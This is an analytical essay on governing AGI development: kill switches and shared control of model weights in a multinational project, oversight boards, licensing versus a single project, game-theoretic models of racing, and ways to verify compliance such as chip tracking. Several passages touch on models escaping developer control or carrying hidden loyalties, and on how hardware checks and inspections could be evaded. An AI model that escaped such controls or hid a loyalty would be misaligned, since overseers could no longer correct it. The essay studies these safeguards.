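If voting failed to restrain the project, the founders could still use the kill switches. Countries hosting data centers outside the United States could cut the power themselves, so the switches matter for the half of the data centers on American soil, where they are hardest to guarantee.

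Shutdown switches in the other founders' capitals would also conflict with security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends physically cutting off the data centers from outside networks, partly to protect the model weights. This rules out a remote shutdown even for the President, who would have to give the order through a designated person inside the project. A switch in Ottawa or The Hague would need a connection into the data center, which spies could attack. The founders could instead post their own officers at the sites, with authority to stop the machines. An American government that was ready to seize a data center could remove the officers first, though it could hardly do so without alerting the governments that sent them.

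The plan leaves open whether one founder could use a switch alone. If so, any of nine governments could halt the project, and one might threaten to do so in a trade dispute. If several had to agree, the United States could prevent a halt by winning over only some of them. The 30 percent rule in the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy is meant as a compromise.

In the footnotes to his plan, MacAskill admits that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept shared switches. He offers a milder variant, suggested by Finnveden, where each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. Governments would find this easier to accept, since no one could destroy another country's property, but the threat is weaker. If the other founders owned half of the chips and destroyed them all, the United States could still run the model on the other half, only more slowly. A government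 with a close rival might fear losing that much speed, but under a successful sole mandate there would be no close rival, so the United States would have less to fear.

### Splitting the model weights

MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to split control of the encrypted weights among the nine founders. Engineers would encrypt the weights with one key, choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and give each founder the polynomial's value at a different point. Six points determine the polynomial, so any six founders could work out the key, but five would learn nothing about it because every possible key would remain equally likely.

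The mathematics is secure, but whoever runs the computer on which six founders combine their shares of the key could copy it. After that, the founders would need ways to control a model that is already running, and researchers have proposed several.

One safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights for particular chips. Under a scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), each chip would hold a private key inside a secure enclosure, and only the chosen chips could decrypt and run the model. Nobody could then move it to a secret data center, but the owner of the building could still try to break open the chips. Nvidia's H100 can already prove to a distant customer that it is running approved software, a feature intended for cloud computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a substantial but narrowing gap remains between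 this and protection against a state that physically holds the chips. The American government would be in that position if half of a joint project's data centers were in the United States.

The founders could also divide the model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* describes splitting the computation so that a monitored data center does a small but essential part, such as one layer of the model, and less closely watched sites do the rest. If the Netherlands and Japan ran that layer, every use of the model would pass through them. They would see how heavily the Americans were using it, and they could refuse to run the layer at any moment without relying on equipment on American soil. This is probably the most useful technical check on a dominant host. However, it would slow the model down, and engineers with all the other layers might be able to train a replacement for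 the missing one.

Other proposals would control training. Belfield and others have suggested that a large training run should begin only after all parties approve it with cryptographic signatures. The idea suits a joint project well, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that calls remote enforcement by hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of guarding weights inside secure hardware, though as one protection among several.

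The project could give every member the model instead of trying to stop the strongest member from using it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers secure devices, built into AI chips, that enforce rules agreed among states. Each member could run the model privately on its own chips, but it could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the other members could not take the model back. This would end the exclusive access that makes one route to a coup possible, and every member would still have the model if the project turned against it. The devices do not exist yet. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that good prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work, and a RAND report estimating that it would take several years before governments could deploy such mechanisms.

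### Seven safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the American government should centralize AGI development, but describes seven features meant to make such a project less dangerous: reporting rules, pause procedures, an oversight board, internal audit and risk monitoring, an office for intelligence and crisis planning, a program to develop verification technology, and a plan for using AI in research. These deal mainly with accidents and loss of control. Hastings-Woodhouse notes in a footnote that the concentration of power is outside the report's scope and that a handful of companies already pose the same risk. Some of the features would still help guard against a seizure of power.

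Staff could report misconduct through a protected dissent channel. A surrogate would present the complaint to keep the employee anonymous, and a panel outside the employee's chain of command would have to resolve it. American law already protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse worries that AI risks are too uncertain to meet that test, and cites a proposal to require only a reasonable belief that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. A technician who suspected a secret loyalty would likewise have good reason for alarm but probably no proof.

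Any technician could also halt a training run, though longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. This is a good rule for accidents, but it would do less to prevent a seizure of power, because the abuse would come from people using a finished model.

The board is the most important of the seven features. Its members would be civilian experts, and Congress would give it authority to approve or refuse each training run at a new scale and each new use of AI in the project's research. It could be patterned on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The President nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. To keep the board from becoming too powerful, Hastings-Woodhouse would limit it as far as possible to technical safety. It could stop a model that seemed likely to escape control, but it could not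 stop a President from using a safe model against political opponents, because the strategic use of AI would be outside its authority.

The auditors have a similar weakness. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, who could demand records and hear from whistleblowers. But inspectors general serve within the executive branch, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in one night in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the crisis-planning office to prepare for a coup by people inside the project, which might have to be stopped with an emergency shutdown or troops. The office would probably sit in the Department of Defense, so it might stop rogue managers but would not stop the president, who commands the department.

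Hastings-Woodhouse would cap how much AI can speed up the project's own research, since a thirtyfold speedup could require 30 times as many hours of human review. The cap is meant to keep people in control of the AI, but it may also limit the project's power, because it would slow the growth of the project's lead over everyone else and give outsiders more time to notice what it was doing.

A joint project could fix some of these weaknesses. Each founding member could appoint a board member and an inspector whom the American President could not dismiss, and staff could complain to any member government. Crisis planners in several capitals would not all answer to the same person. These changes would cost little compared with new chips, and the members could make them before anyone trained a model.

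### What licensing would concentrate

Licensing would spread power among states, but it might not spread power within them. If each country received one license and merged its companies to use it, Hadshar and Davidson's analysis would apply inside each country. Five licenses could leave five governments each closely tied to a national project with no domestic competitor. Engineers in the other four countries might expose faults in models that a government sold abroad, but they would have no access to the models it kept for its own police. Letting several companies in one country hold licenses would preserve more independent centers of power, but it would also complicate bargaining between states.

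Those companies are a concern too. Forethought's note on world government argues that corporate boards were never designed or tested to govern political power. A privately built AGI would by default answer to the chief executive or to the company's governing structure, which the chief executive might outwit or ignore. Even if that structure worked, power would belong to the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small part of society.

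Yet according to the note, a private company is also less likely than a government project to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take control by force. The legal means to do so may already exist in the United States. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, appears to let the President compel companies to accept defense contracts and control who receives essential supplies. A President could use this power to take up the computing power that frontier training needs, creating a monopoly without nationalizing any company, although lawyers dispute how far the power extends. A country with four licensed companies could therefore end up with a single project fairly quickly.

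License conditions could also keep any one project from getting too far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight, cheap public access to models close to the leader's best, and a duty to sell weights to other projects. The duty would cover models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of the leader's best one, so a competitor could never be more than a factor of ten behind. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computation.) They believe such measures, if governments implemented them well, could make it very unlikely that the leader would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. But they had Western companies in mind, and an American government that bans the sale of advanced chips to China would be very unlikely to order OpenAI to sell its weights there.

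### Whether a coalition would restrain its strongest member

MacAskill argues that if several governments ran the project together, each would insist on checks because it would fear losing power to the others. He adds that few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats. A coalition's project would depend on its median leader, who is much less likely to want this than the single leader in charge of a national project.

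A hypothetical example shows how strong this argument could be. Suppose each of nine leaders has a 10 percent chance of wanting autocratic power, independently of the others. If one of them controls the project, the risk is 10 percent. If five of the nine must agree, it falls to about 0.09 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because authoritarian movements spread across borders and a powerful leader can put pressure on the rest. But requiring five leaders to agree would probably still reduce the risk substantially.

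Under MacAskill's own voting weights, the coalition's protection applies only to decisions that need the founders' agreement. The American President, with 52 percent of the votes, decides every ordinary matter, and the risk there is 10 percent again. If the treaty kept the requirement for the founders' agreement and extended it to the use of models inside the project, the partners could restrain the United States on the matters that count most. Without that requirement, they would mainly be paying for a project that another country ran.

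Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global one, partly because a survey of 24 countries found that 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also argues that excluding most of the world matters less than it seems. Moving from one ruler to a project that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while expanding to all 8 billion multiplies it only by a further 80. This is a reasonable way to measure how many moral outlooks would shape the future, but it is less useful to a Chinese official, who would want to know whether anyone could stop the coalition.

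A coalition could protect its citizens better than a national project would. Congress, the courts and elections would still restrain the American government, and the partners would add vetoes, inspectors and half of the data centers. The gain might be partial, because international organizations often have immunity from national courts, and an American judge might find it harder to examine a joint project than a federal agency. States outside the coalition would have no veto, so licensing protects them better. A Chinese government with a comparable system of its own could resist what Washington does with the AI, though that system would not protect China's citizens from their own government.

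## Whether licensed projects would race each other

If China had a system strong enough to resist the American one, American developers would want to beat it. Under licensing, every license holder would have such a rival and might spend less on safety to stay ahead. Researchers have modeled this pressure for more than a decade, and in most of their models it grows with the number of competitors. They disagree about how to relieve it, which matters more to anyone drafting license terms.

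### Why a careful team loses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest of these models. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

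A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the others. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If µ, the maximum skill a team can have, is small, a careless team can easily overtake a better one, but if µ is large, teams differ so much in ability that dropping precautions rarely changes the winner.

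Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose three license holders are bitter rivals (e = 1), µ is 1, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All three start with the same safety level s, and one lowers its own by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, which here equals s, so the cut gains the team 0.01 × s. But the team would have won a third of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, so it loses 0.01/3. The gain and loss are equal when s is 1/3. Above that level, each team benefits from cutting its precautions further. In equilibrium, safety is therefore a third of its maximum, and the chance of disaster is two-thirds.

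With n teams the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ is at least as large as en. Two bitter rivals would run a 50 percent risk and five an 80 percent risk. A team without rivals would take every precaution, because cutting them would gain it nothing. That result makes a single project look safer than it may be, because it assumes that rivalry is the only reason to hurry and that full precautions remove all danger. A government might want results before an election, and nobody yet knows what full precautions against superintelligence would be.

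Enmity and information also change the danger. The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 0.5 and µ is 1.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 72.2% | 67.2% |

Halving the enmity cuts the risk for three teams that know nothing about anyone's capability from 67 to 33 percent. The risk rises when teams know more, which Armstrong and colleagues did not expect. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take fewer precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, it takes half of the possible precautions. In 2013, they thought the case where teams know nothing was close to reality, since developers knew their resources but not how hard AI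 would be to build. Today's developers can compare their public models on dozens of tests, so the cases where teams know their own capability or everyone's are probably closer.

Adding teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with more teams. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. This supports licensing several projects if the quality of research matters more than haste in determining who reaches superintelligence first.

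### When rivals can see each other and respond

The teams in that model choose once and cannot react, but license holders would deal with one another for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

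In a model of two competing firms, whether they race depends on how dangerous it is to move faster than safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium, and equally advanced firms can keep each other from outpacing safety research without a regulator. In between, either outcome can last, and the firms' expectations of each other determine which one occurs. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint easier to sustain.

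In a long relationship, news of a close rival can show that the rival is keeping to the agreed pace, whereas in a one-time race it can only make a team rush. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Inspectors of licensed projects would therefore have to look at the models that companies use internally as well as those they sell.

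A firm that has fallen behind is harder to restrain. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower always races until it has caught up. People seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were lagging were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also adjusted to their opponent's earlier choices. A game played by volunteers is thin evidence about governments, but an agreement that kept China permanently seven to nine months behind would leave it in the position where both the firms in the model and the volunteers took the most risk.

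### Whether restraint pays for a state

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models when two countries would hold back from racing to build AGI. Each chooses normal or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first drops from 0.5 to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of catastrophe. A country gains by accelerating against a rival that develops normally when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c.

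Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, which makes the left side 12. If c is 10, two careful countries expect 70 each, but either could expect 72 by accelerating alone. Both therefore accelerate and end up with 60 each, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 15, a country that accelerates alone expects only 67, so neither has a reason to accelerate if the other holds back. But each would still accelerate if it believed the other would. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, in which each country mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back.

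Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is always of this second kind, which they call a trust dilemma. A state has a reason to race only if it thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, racing invites a preventive attack, makes loss of control more likely and more deadly, and gives whoever runs the AI power over the winner's own political system. A well-informed state would therefore prefer that nobody raced.

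Their illustration gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (The printed table swaps the last two numbers, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. That threshold is low, but it depends on the numbers chosen. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival will hold back.

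Katzke and Futerman also show how a cautious state can end up racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers China building superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build, even though it accepts that the project might end humanity.

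The weak point in the argument is that leaders may not see the danger. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which puts a high value on A and leaves out c. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks in the same way, and acknowledge that the game would change if they did not. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a model of the race to include existential risks that build up over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In all of these accounts, cooperation depends on governments believing that the risks are large.

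In a longer version of the RAND game, AGI might arrive in any round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the threat of returning to a race can deter both sides from cheating. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain in which to punish a cheat, and the temptation to cheat approaches its level in the one-time game. Countries would therefore be most tempted to break licensing terms when the models were most dangerous.

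### Rules about safety and rules about speed

A licensing body could require every project to spend more on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this would achieve by modeling competing laboratories during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a single rule fixed the same research effort for all three, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

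The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so comparing the results is more useful than relying on any single percentage. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories and 81 percent with four or five. It does not rise from four to five because the laboratories are already putting all the computing power they can into research.

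Each laboratory hurries for two reasons: it might win the market by being first, and it bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan finds that ending the competition for the market would cut the risk from 75 to 12 percent. Making each laboratory bear the full danger of its own research, while leaving that competition in place, would cut it only to 33 percent. The race is therefore driven mostly by competition for the market, although the exact share depends on which cause one removes first.

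If every laboratory had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. A common rule limited to a one-year delay would reduce it only somewhat more, to 47 percent. Under the safety requirement the laboratories would still race, and the risk would not fall further partly because they would respond by putting all their remaining computing power into making their models more capable.

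Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. One company cannot fix this by itself, because when a single laboratory in the model slows to the safer pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.

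Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors and military advantage. A government that wanted the lead for military reasons would have more to gain from speed than a company competing for customers, so the model's estimates may understate how hard states would race.

### The arithmetic of several projects

Several projects would also mean several chances for something to go wrong, even if none of them hurried. If each had an independent 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one failure would be 14.3 percent with three projects and 22.6 percent with five. To match the 5 percent risk of a single project, the rules would have to cut each project's risk to about 1.7 percent with three projects or about 1 percent with five.

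Shared flaws would change these figures. Suppose 2.5 percentage points of each project's risk come from a flaw common to all of them, such as a test that misses a dangerous behavior, and the rest is independent. Three projects would then have a combined risk of 9.8 percent. If all of the risk came from shared flaws, three projects would be no more dangerous than one.

The comparison also assumes that a single project would be as safe as each of the three. Its risk could easily exceed 14.3 percent if it were badly run, or if it pooled everyone's chips and moved faster than any licensed project could.

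Racing might increase the risk of each licensed project. If each project's risk rose from 5 to 8 percent, three projects would together have a 22 percent chance of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so more teams increase competitive pressure without adding more chances of disaster. A simple calculation that holds each project's risk fixed counts the added chances but leaves out the pressure. Licensing could produce both, and its supporters have to show that common rules would reduce them.

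The least cautious developer may be unlicensed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most had no chance of reaching the frontier, but a licensing agreement would have to keep out any that later became able to reach it.

One project's discovery could also make the others safer. A state that learned how to align advanced AI would have reason to share the method, since no state wants its rivals to lose control, and the others would probably adopt it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which block the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. More projects would mean more chances to discover such a method, but also more chances for a project to lose control of its AI.

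Rendall and colleagues attribute the risks of defeat, war and loss of control to racing. Licensing would ease the first two most directly, because parity makes defeat less likely and an authorization is a promise not to attack. It would do little to prevent loss of control, which could still happen in a peaceful race between equals.

### Competing to be safer

Competition sometimes improves safety. Competing companies have reasons to expose one another's faults. Hadshar and Davidson add that companies may also publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them. They think these races to the top would partly offset races to the bottom, but do not know which would be stronger with AGI.

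Customer pressure should work best against faults that customers can see. A bank will stop using a model that leaks its records, but it can't tell whether the next model might escape its developer's control. The harm from such an escape would reach everyone, including people who had bought from a more careful company. A licensing body could help buyers choose by publishing comparable test results for every project, though a military customer might still prefer the more capable system.

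Hadshar and Davidson note that teams inside a single project could also race each other, for example to have their design chosen for the next model. This is probably a much milder problem than a race between licensed projects, because a team that loses still works for the organization that wins, so its enmity is low, and one management can stop all the teams at once. In the formula for uninformed teams, five teams with an enmity of 0.1 and a µ of 1 would take every precaution.

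Regulation could also reduce racing between separate companies. Hadshar and Davidson think this is fairly feasible in the West, which is one reason they think merging the Western projects would achieve less than it seems to. Regulation is less likely to reduce racing between the United States and China, which have no common regulator.

### How one bloc's project affects the other's speed

A single project that left out a major power would not end the race with that power. Pooling chips might lengthen its members' lead over that power, as MacAskill hopes, and give them more time to pause.

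Hadshar and Davidson doubt that merging Western projects would extend the West's lead over China. China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps faster and more efficiently, which could even shrink the gap. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the Western project. China might also blockade Taiwan to cut off the project's chips, or try harder to steal its model weights, and a lead matters less if the rival may steal the finished system. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause. On balance, they expect a merger to intensify the race with China.

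A merger could increase enmity between the remaining teams enough to cancel out its benefit. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for uninformed teams, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. With three American developers, one Chinese developer and an enmity of 0.5, the product is 2. If the Americans merged and this doubled the enmity to 1, there would be only two teams, but the product would still be 2 and the danger would be the same.

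Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing yet, partly because they see less of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public behavior is weak evidence about secret programs, but if they are right, a Western project founded to win the race would help create one. This objection applies only to a single project run by one bloc, because licensing would include China from the start, as would a single project whose mandate China had helped design.

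### Terms that would remove the race

To end a race among license holders, the license terms would have to make hurrying useless. In the RAND model, this means raising x toward one-half. At one-half, a country that cuts corners is no more likely to finish first, so neither country gains by accelerating, however large the prize. A limit on the pace of development, such as Amodei's waiting period, would do this more directly than a duty to spend money on safety. The limit would have to cover every license holder, including government laboratories. By Gan's estimates, it would also have to last much longer than a year to reduce the risk to a low level.

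An equal delay for everyone would still leave the follower behind, with the strongest motive to cheat. The other license holders could reduce that motive by making second place more attractive, for instance by sharing income from the leading models or selling access to them. This raises B in the RAND model. Some American policies, such as a crackdown on distillation, make second place less attractive and so strengthen China's motive to be first.

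The most thorough remedy would be for license holders to share their discoveries. Gan shows that if every laboratory published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. A delay of even a few months would bring back some of the competition, as would any research a laboratory kept private. Sharing only among license holders would keep the findings from other countries, but it would require the United States and China to give each other their most valuable secrets, which neither is likely to do while it still hopes to win.

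Penalties would also have to take effect quickly. Exclusion from next year's chip sales would not deter a developer that expected to have superintelligence by then, so inspectors would need the power to stop a training run or an AI research program already under way. The safety standard would have to be strict enough to make each of three projects about three times as safe as the single project they replaced.

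Terms like these would leave license holders little room to compete at the frontier. Each government would still have its own system, but the license holders would develop at the same pace, share much of what they learned and stop when inspectors told them to, much as the sites of a single project would.

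## Whether outsiders could check compliance

Under national licensing, inspectors would have to judge what happens inside permitted training runs, because they could order a license holder to stop only if they knew what it was doing. A single international project mostly avoids this extra work. Both designs require a search for secret projects.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a data center did the computing its owner declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the data center did no other large job, and that nobody has left a data center or a large stock of chips undeclared. A determined cheat would choose the violation least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations with each of the first three checks but only 40 percent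 of hidden data centers, their chance of catching that cheat is about 40 percent.

Authorizing only one project makes the first three checks easier, but hidden data centers are about equally hard to find under both designs. If the search for hidden data centers is the weakest check, one project is no easier to police than several.

### What rivals can see without an agreement

Without inspectors, states would have to rely on spies and satellites. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that these are not good enough for MAIM, which assumes that rivals can tell when a project has become dangerous. Intelligence agencies would mostly count chips, data centers and computing power. Better algorithms can matter as much, which is partly why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough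 might also come too quickly for agencies to understand it in time, and the work is spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, and recommend an attack. Or they might miss a new model design and recommend no response.

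A joint authorization would reduce the danger of false alarms more than the danger of hidden violations. An inspector inside a building can tell a cloud service from a training run much better than a satellite can. States with ambiguous evidence would also have options other than attacking. Baker and colleagues suggest that they ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer checks or a temporary pause. But a laboratory could fairly easily hide a new algorithm from inspectors, because it takes up almost no space. A single authorized project has an advantage here, since inspectors would have one set of researchers to watch instead of the many that licensing would allow.

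The commentator thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones, partly because they have close ties to the government. If so, Washington would learn more from inspections than Beijing would.

### Counting chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommend that states track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Each state would declare its AI chips, and inspectors would visit to count them and install cameras to make sure none left. Officials would also follow every new chip from the factory to its data center. Very few companies can make such chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

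Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) think that tracking new chips is feasible today, because in the worst case governments could halt production. They compared eight verification proposals, including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Seven of the eight use on-site inspectors, and seven use a registry of chip locations.

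Inspections could start immediately, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but they take a lot of labor and leave gaps between visits. The strictest audits are not yet feasible, because inspectors would have to arrive at short notice, take sample chips apart and monitor continuously for deception. A chip's approximate location could also be verified by how fast it answers signals from servers around the world. This would reduce the number of visits needed, but an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

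Chips that states already have are harder to account for than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and the others belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for ten secret clusters of 100,000 chips.

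Under either design, inspectors would have to visit more than the well-known AI developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts most of the world's AI computing power outside those companies, so inspectors would spend much of their time with cloud providers and other firms that had no wish to build frontier AI.

### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the owner to account for how the chips were used. Suppose a data center has 20,000 chips, which can provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The owner lists every job and the chip-hours it took. Inspectors pick some jobs at random, rerun them and check whether the results match. If 5 percent of the listed jobs are false and inspectors rerun 100, they have a 99.4 percent chance of picking at least one false job. If only 1 percent are false, the chance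 falls to 63 percent.

Some hours will probably stay unexplained. Suppose 10 percent of this data center's hours do. Nvidia's H100 chip does at most about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps a third of that during training. The owner could then do about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a month in the unexplained hours. This would hardly matter if the compute threshold were 10^27, but if it were 10^25, the owner could reach it in six months using those hours alone.

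Rerunning the jobs also requires a computer that both sides trust not to leak the owner's secrets, and nobody has built one. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include this method, although it is one of the most direct ways to expose a false declaration.

A cruder method would work better under a sole mandate than under licensing. Scher and Thiergart describe splitting a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a data center can still run a chatbot for customers, but it can't efficiently take part in a large training run. Engineers could make the split with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. Under a sole mandate, states could require the split in nearly every data center outside the authorized project, with exceptions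 for companies that train smaller models. But license holders need data centers that can train frontier models, so inspectors would have to examine what those data centers do.

Engineers have proposed several devices for checking compliance. Some would be built into the chips, some would intercept data passing between chips, and some would measure power use to see whether it fits the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all traffic between a data center and the outside world for later checks, but it is only a schematic design. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to be ready sooner, but the success of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how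 loyal those people are.

### Judging what a licensed project does

Even with a complete account of what a project ran, inspectors would still have to decide whether it was allowed. This would be much harder under licensing, because the license terms would have to separate acceptable research from research that went too far.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define capabilities research for a rule that would limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They wanted a definition that was hard to evade and simple enough that experts would mostly agree on each case. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They also note that counting everything an AI company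 does would meet all their requirements. A sole mandate applies nearly this rule to everyone outside the project, but only above the threshold.

An intelligence recursion could escape both kinds of inspection, since it need not involve a large training run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) concentrates on detecting unauthorized development. It leaves to later research the detection of unauthorized uses of AI, including AI research that could set off uncontrolled development. Under a sole mandate, inspectors looking for large training runs could therefore miss a company that was using thousands of copies of a legal model to design a better one. Under licensing, inspectors would already be inside the companies most likely to try this, and would have a better chance of noticing it, provided the license let them see how the companies used their own models.

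### Inspectors that reveal only a verdict

A license holder might refuse to show its model to a rival's inspectors but allow a computer to test it and report only whether it passed. Some AI chips already have a feature meant for this, called Confidential Computing. The developer encrypts its model, the inspectors encrypt their test questions, and both give access only to one program, which they have read beforehand. The chip runs that program and signs the result without revealing the questions to the developer or the model to the inspectors.

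A pass-or-fail verdict leaks only one bit of information, while a large model takes up trillions of bits. The British government's AI Security Institute has piloted the approach with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions.

Fixed tests can find only the problems their designers thought of. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could carry out a more open-ended examination without revealing the details. Such a system would be an ideal inspector under licensing, because it could read a rival's code and then erase what it had read. But each government would have to be sure that the other had not built a hidden loyalty into it. The tests are also immature. If a government were told only that a rival's model had failed, it would have to decide whether to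 threaten an attack without knowing the reason for the failure.

Members of a joint project could inspect the model themselves. Secret verdicts would still be useful to states outside the project, such as China in the plan for an "Intelsat for AGI". Without them, those states would have to take the members' word that the project was keeping to its terms.

### Finding a hidden data center

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous AI requires less computing power, the first check to fail is finding hidden data centers. A facility with 10,000 chips like the H100 uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size and visible in satellite images. A facility with 1,000 chips could have the same rooftop chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, a computer program that looked for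 data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample.

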